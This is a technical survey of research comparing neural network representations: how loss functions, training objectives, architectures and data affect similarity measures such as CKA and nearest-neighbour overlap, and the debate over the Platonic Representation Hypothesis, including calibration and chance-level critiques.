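The smallest change to a training objective keeps the labels and alters only the loss function, which determines how wrong answers are penalised. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine losses, including cross-entropy and squared error. They then used CKA to compare networks trained with different losses. The representations were very similar through most of the network and differed consistently only from about the thirteenth of its 16 blocks.

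In the last hidden layer, the differences were large. The team measured how tightly each class clusters there:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between images of the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all images. A class separation of 1 means that each class has shrunk to a single point. Networks trained with cross-entropy scored 0.35 and those trained with squared error scored 0.85, although they classified 77.0 and 77.2 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. The networks with tighter clusters lost information that other tasks need. A linear classifier trained to recognise dishes of food was 74.6 per cent accurate using features from the cross-entropy networks and 39.8 per cent accurate using features from the squared-error networks. Stronger augmentation, by contrast,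 raised ImageNet accuracy without changing class separation much.

All nine losses use the same labels. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) made a larger change in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* by comparing supervised training with SimCLR, which uses no labels. They trained three ResNet-50s with each method on CIFAR-10. Each block of a ResNet computes an update and adds it to the block's input, so they could compare both the updates and the running totals.

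The updates were similar only in the earliest layers, but the running totals stayed similar through the middle of the network. Grigg and colleagues conclude that the two methods reach similar representations by different routes. Some of this similarity may carry over from the early layers, since each running total includes the earlier ones.

In the last group of blocks, the running totals diverged quickly. To find out why, the team altered the test images in two different ways and computed CKA between a network's representations of the two versions. In SimCLR, this score rose with depth, most steeply in the last few layers, as its objective requires. In the supervised network, it fell until the last group of blocks and then rose slightly. CKA between each layer and the class labels rose steadily in both networks, but much faster at the end of the supervised one. Learning to ignore the alterations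 thus also brought images of the same class together in SimCLR, but the supervised network learned the classes without learning to ignore the alterations.

The networks in this comparison also differed in training length and data augmentation. SimCLR trained for 1,300 epochs (passes over the data) with strong augmentation, while the supervised networks trained for 300 epochs with only crops and flips. Either difference could explain part of the late divergence.

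Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, came closer to isolating the objective. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs with the same augmentations but two different contrastive objectives. The supervised objective treats all images of the same class as matches, while the self-supervised one, like SimCLR's, pushes apart different images even if they belong to the same class. The average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class in the supervised network, but only 1.19 times in the self-supervised one. So the objective can change how a network arranges images even when the architecture, images and augmentations stay the same.

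### Similar errors under different objectives

Networks with different final layers may still behave alike. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared the mistakes of eight self-supervised networks with those of 24 supervised ones. Their measure, error consistency, corrects for the agreement that two networks of a given accuracy would reach by chance:

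$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both networks get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two networks that are each 80 per cent accurate would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68$ per cent of images by chance. If they agree on 84 per cent, $\kappa$ is $0.16/0.32 = 0.5$.

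The test images were silhouettes, edge drawings and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On all three sets, a self-supervised network agreed with a supervised one about as much as two networks of the same kind agreed with each other. Both kinds also relied more on texture than on shape, unlike people.

SimCLR was a partial exception. It was much more robust to random noise and low contrast than the others, and relied less on texture. Geirhos and colleagues could not tell whether this came from its objective or its data augmentation. They cite work by Hermann and colleagues in which augmentation influenced the preference for shape more than either architecture or objective did.

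The agreement between the two groups is notable because the supervised networks came from eleven architecture families, while the self-supervised ones were all ResNet-50s. But all eight self-supervised networks used contrastive objectives, so the result may not hold for a masked autoencoder. They also needed linear probes trained on ImageNet labels, which may have made their errors more like those of the supervised networks.

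### Convolutional networks and transformers

Changing the architecture can shift a representation to a different depth. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) computed CKA between every layer of a vision transformer and every layer of a ResNet. Most of their models were trained to classify images from JFT-300M, a very large labelled dataset.

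The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The last third of the transformer's layers did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet, probably because these layers mainly update an extra vector that the transformer uses for classification. Comparing layers at the same relative depth would therefore have missed much of the similarity.

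In the early layers, a convolutional filter combines only neighbouring pixels, but a transformer's attention heads can also pass information between distant patches. Raghu and colleagues compared groups of heads from the transformer's first block with the ResNet's early layers. CKA was highest for the heads that attended to nearby patches and fell steadily as the heads attended to more distant ones.

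The difference between the transformers and the ResNet also depended on the training data. When the researchers trained their larger transformers on ImageNet alone, the early layers did not learn to attend to nearby parts of the image, and accuracy was much lower. With more images, the transformers learned some of the local processing that is built into the ResNet. Comparing architectures on a single dataset can therefore overstate or understate how much they differ in general.

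### Sorting models by architecture and objective

Larger collections of models make it possible to ask which factor groups them. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 models that had all learned from the same ImageNet photographs. They sorted the models into families by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each similarity measure, they calculated how clearly it separates the families:

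$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the similarity scores within a family or between families.

| Measure | What it compares | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Tables of dissimilarities between images | 3.95 |
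| Linear CKA | Tables of similarities between images | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Neurons, paired as closely as possible | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Activations after the best rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | Activations after the best linear map | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | Weighted sums of neurons that correlate most | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | The same, after removing low-variance directions | 1.02 |

Model families differ less under measures that allow more flexible transformations between representations. Much of the effect of architecture and objective is therefore on how networks arrange images in representation space, which a linear map can often undo. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that networks trained with different objectives can be stitched together even when their CKA is low.

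Which factor matters more also depends on the measure. RSA alone roughly separated convolutional networks from transformers. When Wu and colleagues combined all the measures into one score, self-supervised ResNets grouped with self-supervised transformers instead of with supervised ResNets. They describe this as a single cluster of all self-supervised models, but they report that masked autoencoders grouped with ConvNeXt and Swin, two designs that mix features of convolutional networks and transformers. Objectives that use no labels can therefore produce quite different representations. All the models were trained on the same images, but self-supervised methods often use stronger augmentation, which could contribute to the grouping.

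Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, reached a different conclusion using 162 models and 22,248 pictures of objects. They broke down each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions, such as one with high values for pictures of animals. They then matched dimensions one to one between every pair of models. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its matches in the other models, corrected for the agreement that remains after shuffling the pictures.

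Universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. By comparison, repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84. To isolate the effect of architecture, Mahner and colleagues compared 64 models that had all learned ImageNet classification. Average universality did not differ significantly among convolutional networks, transformers and two other designs. It also did not differ significantly among image models trained on the same 15 million captioned photographs with SimCLR's objective, CLIP's objective or both.

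The objective did matter in one comparison. Among ResNet-50s that learned different visual tasks from the same images, those that recognised objects or scenes had the largest number of universal dimensions, and those that performed simple image processing had the fewest. The type of task accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between these networks. But all of them scored low, which Mahner and colleagues attribute to the narrowness of the training tasks.

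They conclude that no single factor accounts for universality, but the tests are too small to show that the factors have no effect. The comparison of SimCLR and CLIP used nine models, and the estimated effect of the objective was large (38 per cent of the variation) but not statistically significant. A second limitation is that universality is an average of how much a model has in common with all the others, so two groups could have equal scores even if the models in each resembled one another more than they resembled those in the other group. Wu and colleagues looked for this kind of difference.

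### Do similarities carry over from one dataset to another?

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) compares 64 vision models on 23 datasets, because two models can have similar representations of one set of images and different representations of another. The models include supervised classifiers, self-supervised models and image-text models such as CLIP. The datasets include everyday photographs and images of flowers, aircraft, textures and tissue samples.

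The method has four steps:

1. Choose a dataset $A$ and compute CKA between the final representations of every two models. With 64 models, this gives a list $s_A$ of 2,016 scores.
2. Do the same for another dataset $B$ to get $s_B$, with the pairs of models in the same order.
3. Calculate the Pearson correlation $\rho(s_A, s_B)$. It is high if the pairs that are relatively similar on $A$ are also relatively similar on $B$.
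4. Repeat this for all 253 pairs of datasets, and then for pairs of models from particular groups, such as self-supervised models only.

Across all models, the correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The order of the similarities therefore largely held across datasets, although the scores themselves changed. Similarities were most consistent between self-supervised models and least consistent between image-text models and supervised classifiers. Whether a model was a convolutional network or a transformer made little difference, and model size mattered less than the objective.

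Self-supervised models had high consistency, but the image-text models had the highest CKA with each other. Suppose three pairs of self-supervised models score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on photographs of flowers and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on tissue samples. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, although no pair is very similar. Now suppose three pairs of image-text models score 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91 on flowers and 0.91, 0.90 and 0.92 on tissue. All three pairs are very similar, but the correlation is −0.5 because the pairs rank differently on the two datasets.

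The example also shows a weakness of the method, which is that small fluctuations can lower the correlation when a group's scores are close together, while widely spread scores can keep it high. Ciernik and colleagues note that self-supervised models learn from very different tasks, which may partly explain their consistency. They prefer the explanation that labels and captions tie a representation to particular categories, so it generalises less well to images outside those categories. They also suggest that the layers they used for self-supervised models may be further from the training task than the layers they used for the other models.

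The title credits the objective, but the models' objectives and training data varied together. None of the image-text models had trained on ImageNet, and only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets. Every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was a supervised classifier. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but argue that data matters less, because models trained on the standard ImageNet with various objectives did not show the low consistency of the ImageNet-21k group. This evidence is indirect, and training on less diverse images did change the consistency noticeably.

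### Changing the data and the task separately

Researchers can isolate the effect of one factor by training new models that differ only in that factor. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, comparing pairs of image classifiers, image generators and small language models, with the same architecture within each pair. To test the effect of data, they trained both models on the same classes but varied the share of training examples the models had in common. In nearly all cases, the CKA similarity between the models rose as this share grew.

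One experiment varied the task using 800,000 pictures that each contain a shape, a digit and a colour. Two classifiers trained on the same pictures in every condition, but the attributes they had to identify varied. In one condition, the first model learned only the shapes and the second only the digits. In others, the two tasks shared one attribute, and in the last both models had to identify all three. CKA between the models rose as their tasks overlapped more.

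Li and colleagues also used mutual information to measure how well the amount of overlap predicts CKA. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 when both increased together. The higher value for the task does not mean that the task matters more than the data, since the two experiments used different images, and a factor can predict CKA well even if it changes CKA only slightly. In the task experiment, the number of classes also grew from 8 or 10 to 800 as the overlap increased, so some of the rise in CKA may come from both models learning a more detailed task.

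All of these classifiers learned from labels. Liu and colleagues made the comparison closest to DINOv2 and CLIP. They trained CLIP and the original DINO from scratch on the same 10 million images, with the same vision transformer architecture and 20 passes over the data, but only CLIP received the captions. A linear probe on ImageNet scored 65.8 per cent for CLIP and 66.4 for DINO.

Despite these nearly equal scores, the two models grouped images differently. Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same text, while those similar only in DINO tended to share colours or style. CLIP was also much better at telling car models apart, scoring 74.7 per cent to DINO's 54.1.

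Captions therefore change what a model represents, even when the images and architecture are the same. The size of the effect is less clear, because Liu and colleagues chose image pairs on which the models disagreed and did not report an overall similarity score such as CKA. The augmentation may also have differed, because DINO has to compare different crops of one image, which CLIP's objective does not require.

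### Untrained networks can score higher than trained ones

Some similarity exists before training begins. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science and common sense, using each model's activations at the last token of each problem. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612 with each other, compared with 0.864 for versions with random weights. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

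Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared transformer design, and that training makes the models less similar. Consistent with this, Brown and colleagues found that neurons matched better between untrained image networks than between trained ones.

CKA could be misleading here, because it can be high for unrelated representations when a layer has many neurons and there are few inputs. If two layers with $p$ neurons each contain nothing but independent random noise, their CKA on $n$ inputs is approximately

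$$\frac{p}{p+n}$$

With 800 problems and 4,096 neurons, a common width for language models of this size, that is $4096/4896 \approx 0.84$. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which makes the bias smaller. But if training concentrates the variation in fewer directions, the bias would be larger for untrained networks than for trained ones. Subtracting the mean activation, as Usama and Chang did, does not remove this bias.

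Chance cannot explain the nearest-neighbour result, however. With five neighbours among 800 problems, two unrelated representations would share less than 1 per cent of their neighbours, but the untrained models shared 59 per cent. This similarity need not come from the architecture alone. Random weights can roughly preserve which inputs resemble each other, so two untrained models may both place problems with the same words or format close together. The problems came from four collections with different styles, which would make such agreement easy.

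Usama and Chang found a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, where each token enters the model, and take this as evidence that the similarity does not come from overlap between the models' vocabularies. But at that layer, the last token's activations contain no information about the rest of the problem. If every problem ended with the same token, there would be no differences between problems to compare.

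The trained models' CKA, which averaged 0.612, also varied widely between layers. It was 0.875 before the layer where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 after it. In the middle layers it reached 0.944, higher than the untrained models' average, so training does not make models less alike at every depth.

In image models, by contrast, Mahner and colleagues found that untrained networks scored near the bottom of their universality scale, which corrects for chance. Random weights therefore do not produce the dimensions that trained image models share. This is compatible with Usama and Chang's result if what untrained networks share has little to do with what trained networks share. For example, a CKA of 0.864 between two untrained models may come mainly from the wording of a problem, and a CKA of 0.612 between two trained models from its subject.

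## Do more capable networks become more alike?

Morcos and colleagues found that wider image classifiers were both more accurate and more alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the much broader proposal that networks with different objectives, training data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces".

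"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" defines a statistical model of reality as a representation of the joint distribution of the events that produce the data, meaning which events happen and how often they happen together. A photograph of a red ball and the words "a red ball" are two records of one event, so a model trained on images and a model trained on text could both learn about it. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which the shadows on the wall, which are all the prisoners see of the world, correspond to the training data.

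Comparing models can show whether they are alike and whether the similarity grows with capability. It gives only indirect evidence that their shared representations reflect the world, since similar models could also share mistakes.

### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. To measure capability, they trained linear probes for 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80 per cent of the best score among the 78. They grouped the models by number of tasks solved and computed the nearest-neighbour overlap within each group, using $k=10$ and 1,000 photographs of places. The models that solved the most tasks were the most alike.

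This comparison does not separate capability from training data or architecture. Sixty of the models were ResNets trained with contrastive learning, many of them on synthetic images, and 17 were vision transformers trained with methods such as MAE, DINO and CLIP. A network trained only on synthetic images will probably solve few tasks and represent photographs unusually. The most capable models may therefore have been alike partly because they were trained on similar photographs.

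The comparison of vision with language used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers, including MAE, DINOv2, CLIP and supervised classifiers. For each vision model and language model, the procedure was as follows:

1. Pass the images through the vision model and the captions through the language model.
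2. For each image, find the ten nearest images in the vision model. For its caption, find the ten nearest captions in the language model.
3. Compute the neighbour overlap between the two models, treating an image and its caption as the same input.
4. Repeat this for every combination of a vision layer and a language layer, and keep the highest score.

Language models that predicted web text better had more neighbours in common with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Better vision models also had more neighbours in common with the language models. CLIP had the most, but it learned from captions, which could explain the overlap. DINOv2 learned from images alone, so its overlap with the language models is better evidence of convergence.

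The highest score was about 0.16, which means that 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched on average. Unrelated models would match on about 0.1 neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether a score of 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

The result also depends on the choice of measure. Huh and colleagues began with CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They chose neighbour overlap partly because CKA also takes into account exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and that similarity may not matter. When they increased the number of neighbours, the trend became less clear.

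Huh and colleagues also concede that some information exists in only one modality. For example, no picture easily conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their mathematical argument assumes that images and texts correspond one to one and carry the same information. Where this fails, the information they share limits how similar the models can become. Huh and colleagues do not know whether this limit matters in practice. In a first test, longer and more detailed captions raised the overlap between the models.

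They also do not expect models built for one narrow task to converge, and they had not seen the same convergence in robotics. Finally, some of the similarity could come from AI developers, who often want their systems to resemble humans and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

### Chance levels and calibration

Larger models tend to have wider layers and more of them, and both can raise a similarity score without any real increase in similarity. Gröger and colleagues worked out how large these effects are.

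The effect of width is the bias that may have raised the CKA of Usama and Chang's untrained language models. It arises because covariances estimated from $n$ inputs are not exactly 0, even for pure noise. If every neuron has a variance of 1, their squares average about $1/n$. The numerator of CKA adds these squares over all $d^2$ pairs of neurons, which gives $d^2/n$. The denominator also includes each neuron's covariance with itself and comes to about $d + d^2/n$. Therefore

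$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d^2/n}{d + d^2/n} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

which is close to $d/n$ when the layer has far fewer neurons than there are inputs. In the comparison of vision with language, the ratio $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8. At these ratios, pure noise would score about 0.16 and 0.89.

Wide layers can inflate CKA even when two representations do share a signal. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the number of inputs stays fixed, the measured CKA between two noisy copies of one random signal approaches 1 as the layers widen, however weak the signal is.

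Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. Each input has $k$ neighbours among $n-1$ candidates. If the representations are unrelated, a neighbour in one has probability $k/(n-1)$ of also being a neighbour in the other, so this is the expected overlap. With $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$ it is 0.0098, regardless of layer width.

Depth matters because Huh and colleagues kept the best score over all pairs of layers. The highest of many chance scores tends to exceed the average one. For $M$ pairs of layers, its expected value is at most

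$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $\mu$ is the chance level for one pair, $\sigma$ measures how much chance scores vary, and $C$ is a constant. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers have 2,304, which raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about a quarter. The effect is smaller when neighbouring layers have similar scores, but it still grows with depth.

Calibration estimates the chance level from the models themselves:

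1. Compute the score for the correct pairs of images and captions, including the maximum over layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, using the same order for every layer, and compute the score again in the same way.
3. Repeat the shuffling a few hundred times.
4. Sort all the scores, including the real one, and take the 95th percentile as the threshold $\tau$.
5. Rescale the real score $s$ so that anything at or below the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

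$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a neighbour overlap of 0.15 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.13.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability.

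| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Aristotelian representation hypothesis, named after Plato's student, is that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the overall arrangement. In the experiments behind it, models did not agree on exact distances even between close neighbours, since a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs fell to about zero after calibration. Comparisons of video models with language models gave the same pattern, although small video models limited the overlap however good the language model was.

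This revision is smaller than the contrast between Plato and Aristotle suggests. Huh and colleagues based their case on neighbour overlap, and that evidence barely changed. Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement, not a refutation. Nearly all the CKA scores also remained above chance, so vision and language models do share some overall structure. The evidence that this shared structure grows with capability is weaker, though the correlation is still positive, at 0.45.

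### Larger collections of images and captions

In a small collection, two inputs can be neighbours only because nothing closer is available. If only a few of 1,024 images show cars, those few will probably be close together in any competent model. With millions of images, a car's nearest neighbour in a vision model may be another car in the same pose, while the nearest caption in a language model may name the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision and language models still agree on neighbours in collections this large.

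In one test, the original 1,024 pairs remained the queries, but their neighbours came from collections of up to 15 million pairs. The overlap in nearest neighbours between DINOv2 and a language model from the OpenLLaMA family fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k=10$, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at $k=1$. When $k$ instead grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1 per cent, the overlap stayed about the same.

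The relation with capability also depended on how many neighbours were compared. Among a million pairs, better language models no longer shared more neighbours with DINOv2 at $k=10$, but they did when $k$ was 1 per cent of the collection. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that Gröger and colleagues' "local" agreement is coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1 per cent.

An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would produce with 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues reply that models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail, so a score far above chance but below 1 per cent shows only partial agreement.

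Shi and colleagues object that a larger collection at a fixed $k$ makes the test stricter, because the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to the query and the models have to agree on finer distinctions. They repeated the test with 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Each time the collection quadrupled, the overlap at $k=10$ fell by about 55 per cent for a typical pair of a vision model and a language model, about 25 per cent for two vision models, and about 1 per cent for two language models that differed only in their random seed.

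The stricter test therefore explains why the overlap can fall, but not why it falls so much further between vision and language models than between models of the same modality. Koepke and colleagues also found that models of the same modality kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the largest collections. This suggests that representations can match in fine detail, though those of vision and language models mostly don't match each other that closely.

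#### Newer language models

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend had continued. They tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. They fitted a line to the models Huh and colleagues had used, then used it to predict how well newer, stronger models would agree with DINOv2.

When they measured capability with four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line poorly predicted the newer models' agreement, which had levelled off. Its $R^2$ for these models was between −1.75 and −0.58, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than using the newer models' average. The trend partly continued when they used HellaSwag, a test of common sense ($R^2$ of 0.30), or the prediction of Wikipedia text ($R^2$ of 0.49), but newer models already score close to the maximum on such tests.

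Fine-tuning does not explain why agreement levels off, because models without it showed the same pattern. The vision model, DINOv2, might explain it, because agreement cannot keep rising if DINOv2 lacks the necessary information. Agreement levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but Koepke and colleagues did not test what happens when vision and language models improve together.

World models predict how a scene will change after an action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that several such models grew more alike during training, but that their similarity was partly independent of how well they could plan.

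#### Several captions for one image

The original test pairs each image with only one caption, although many captions could describe it. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each image and another with 12 generated images for each text. As they added captions or images, the neighbour overlap fell.

Part of this fall is an artefact of near-copies in the data. If an image has 12 near-copies, they will be its nearest neighbours, but the nearest neighbour of its single caption must belong to a different image. Koepke and colleagues present the result as a weakness of the test, not as evidence against convergence. When they changed the measure to account for near-copies, the score stayed stable.

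One study compared the vision model DINOv2 with 12 language models on ImageNet photographs that had long generated captions, using the similarity between two vision models as a ceiling. The similarity between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of that ceiling when measured by CKA, which depends mainly on a few large directions, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by the rank order of all distances. More detailed captions increased the similarity up to a length of 100 to 250 words but not beyond, so missing detail does not seem to fully explain the gap.

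Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the detail differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well. When they compared only the distances between images of the same class, agreement between the models reached 77 to 85 per cent of the ceiling, higher than for the full set of distances, so much of the disagreement must lie between classes.

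### Shared relations and shared distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that this changes two things at once. CKA could have lost its trend because it is global or because it depends on distances. They therefore tested all four combinations:

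| | Which inputs are linked | How far apart the linked inputs are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Same nearest neighbours | Same nearest neighbours, at similar distances |
| Global | Same links in the spanning tree | Same links in the spanning tree, with similar lengths |

A minimum spanning tree connects all $n$ inputs with $n-1$ links of the smallest possible total length. It has to join distant groups as well as close neighbours, so You and colleagues treat it as global. They measured the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

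After calibration, this share rose with model size across the 204 pairs, much as neighbour overlap did. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.968. You et al. conclude that models also converge on global relations and that the Aristotelian hypothesis is therefore too narrow.

To test distances, they gave each shared link a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

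Here $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. The constant $\tau$ sets how closely the lengths must agree, and is unrelated to the calibration threshold. If a link is 10 per cent longer in one model, its weight is 0.91 at $\tau=1$, 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$ and almost 0 at $\tau=0.01$.

| Strictness $\tau$ | Local score that remains | Global score that remains |
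|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, because any difference in length lowers the weight. The more informative result is that larger models lost their advantage as the test became stricter, at both the local and the global scale. Larger models are therefore more alike in which inputs they group together, but there is much less evidence that they are more alike in how far apart they place those inputs. Comparisons of video with text gave the same result.

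Small differences in distance could produce these numbers. If every shared link had the same mismatch, keeping 85.6 per cent of the score at $\tau=1$ would mean the lengths differ by about 17 per cent.

Shi and colleagues dispute that the spanning tree is a separate, global test. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link between each input and its nearest neighbour. If such a link were missing, adding it would close a loop that includes a longer link from the same input, and removing the longer link would make the tree shorter. In the models they studied, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by two trees. Comparing trees therefore mostly repeats the neighbour test with $k=1$, which explains why the two scores rise together.

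The other links, which join separate groups, are the real test of global relations. Shi and colleagues found that models usually shared more of these links than expected by chance, but could not establish that the number of shared links grows with model size. The conclusion about distances from You and colleagues does not depend on this, because it also holds for nearest neighbours.

### Ordering the tests by strength

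Shi and colleagues' ranking of criteria, published in October 2026, makes it possible to place these studies on one scale. From the strongest to the weakest, the main criteria are:

1. All distances agree.
2. All distances agree after uniform rescaling. CKA equals 1 only in this case.
3. The order of all distances agrees, from the closest pair of inputs to the most distant.
4. For each input, the order of the other inputs by distance agrees.
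5. For each input, the $k$ nearest neighbours agree.

The order of all distances determines the spanning tree, but for a given $k$, the tree and the nearest neighbours do not determine each other.

In its idealised form, Huh and colleagues' hypothesis implies that networks agree on all distances between inputs. Their evidence comes from a weaker test, which checks only whether networks agree on each input's nearest neighbours. This evidence cannot establish the full hypothesis, but if networks failed a stricter test, that would not contradict the evidence.

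Vision and language models differ in how they order distances, not only in how they scale them. Two models that ordered all distances the same way but stretched large ones differently could pass the neighbour test and fail CKA. Shi and colleagues checked for this by looking for a curve that converts the distances in a vision model into those in a language model. The best curve typically explained at most about 0.1 per cent more of the difference than a straight line did.

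#### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues also question whether Gröger and colleagues' calibration was fair to CKA. For nearest neighbours, every pair of layers has the same chance level. For CKA on $n$ inputs it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d_A\, d_B}}{n-1}$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ estimate how many dimensions each layer really uses. Some layers use many more dimensions than others. When the score is a maximum over layers, the threshold lies close to the highest chance level of any pair of layers, even if a different pair produced the score.

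Calibration can turn a rise in maximum CKA into a fall. Suppose a small model has a maximum CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.05, so its calibrated score is $0.25/0.95 \approx 0.26$. A larger model has a maximum of 0.35, but one of its other layers uses many dimensions and raises the threshold to 0.15, so its calibrated score is $0.20/0.85 \approx 0.24$. If the layers that produced the 0.35 had a threshold of 0.05, calibrating them alone would have given 0.32.

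Shi and colleagues looked for this effect in four families of language models by computing the rank correlation between model size and the maximum CKA with vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the score, but it persisted in Pythia, where the score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either from the middle or the end of the models, the calibrated trend kept the same sign as the uncalibrated one in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

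Their reanalysis weakens the evidence against global convergence but adds little evidence for it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. Shi and colleagues had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would hold if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it fell to −0.88. The order of these two steps therefore cannot be the only reason for the reversal.

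The two papers also report conflicting results for the version of CKA that corrects for small samples. Its chance level is zero for every pair of layers, so calibration should hardly change it. Shi and colleagues found changes of at most 0.06 in each family, but Gröger and colleagues, who pooled the families, reported a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. The pooling may account for some of the difference.

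A more basic problem is that, in the BLOOMZ family at least, whether larger models look more or less like vision models depends on how researchers treat a few extreme activations. This affects neighbour overlap as well as CKA. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activations before comparing models, because transformers often have a few very large ones. With this step, the trends for BLOOMZ in the middle layers were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues only scaled each vector to length 1, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92.

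### Does similarity show what a representation is about?

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even perfect agreement between models would not show that they represent reality. They base this objection on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about the mind. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a dog is present, but sometimes also when a horse is present in poor light. The state correlates with "dog" and even better with "dog, or horse in poor light". Correlation alone cannot settle which of these the state represents, or whether its occurrence in response to a horse is a mistake.

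Measures such as CKA and neighbour overlap compare patterns of similarity, so two models that both confuse horses with dogs in poor light could still agree perfectly. Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents also depends on its function, including how later parts of the system use it. Researchers would therefore have to study what the shared structure does inside each model.

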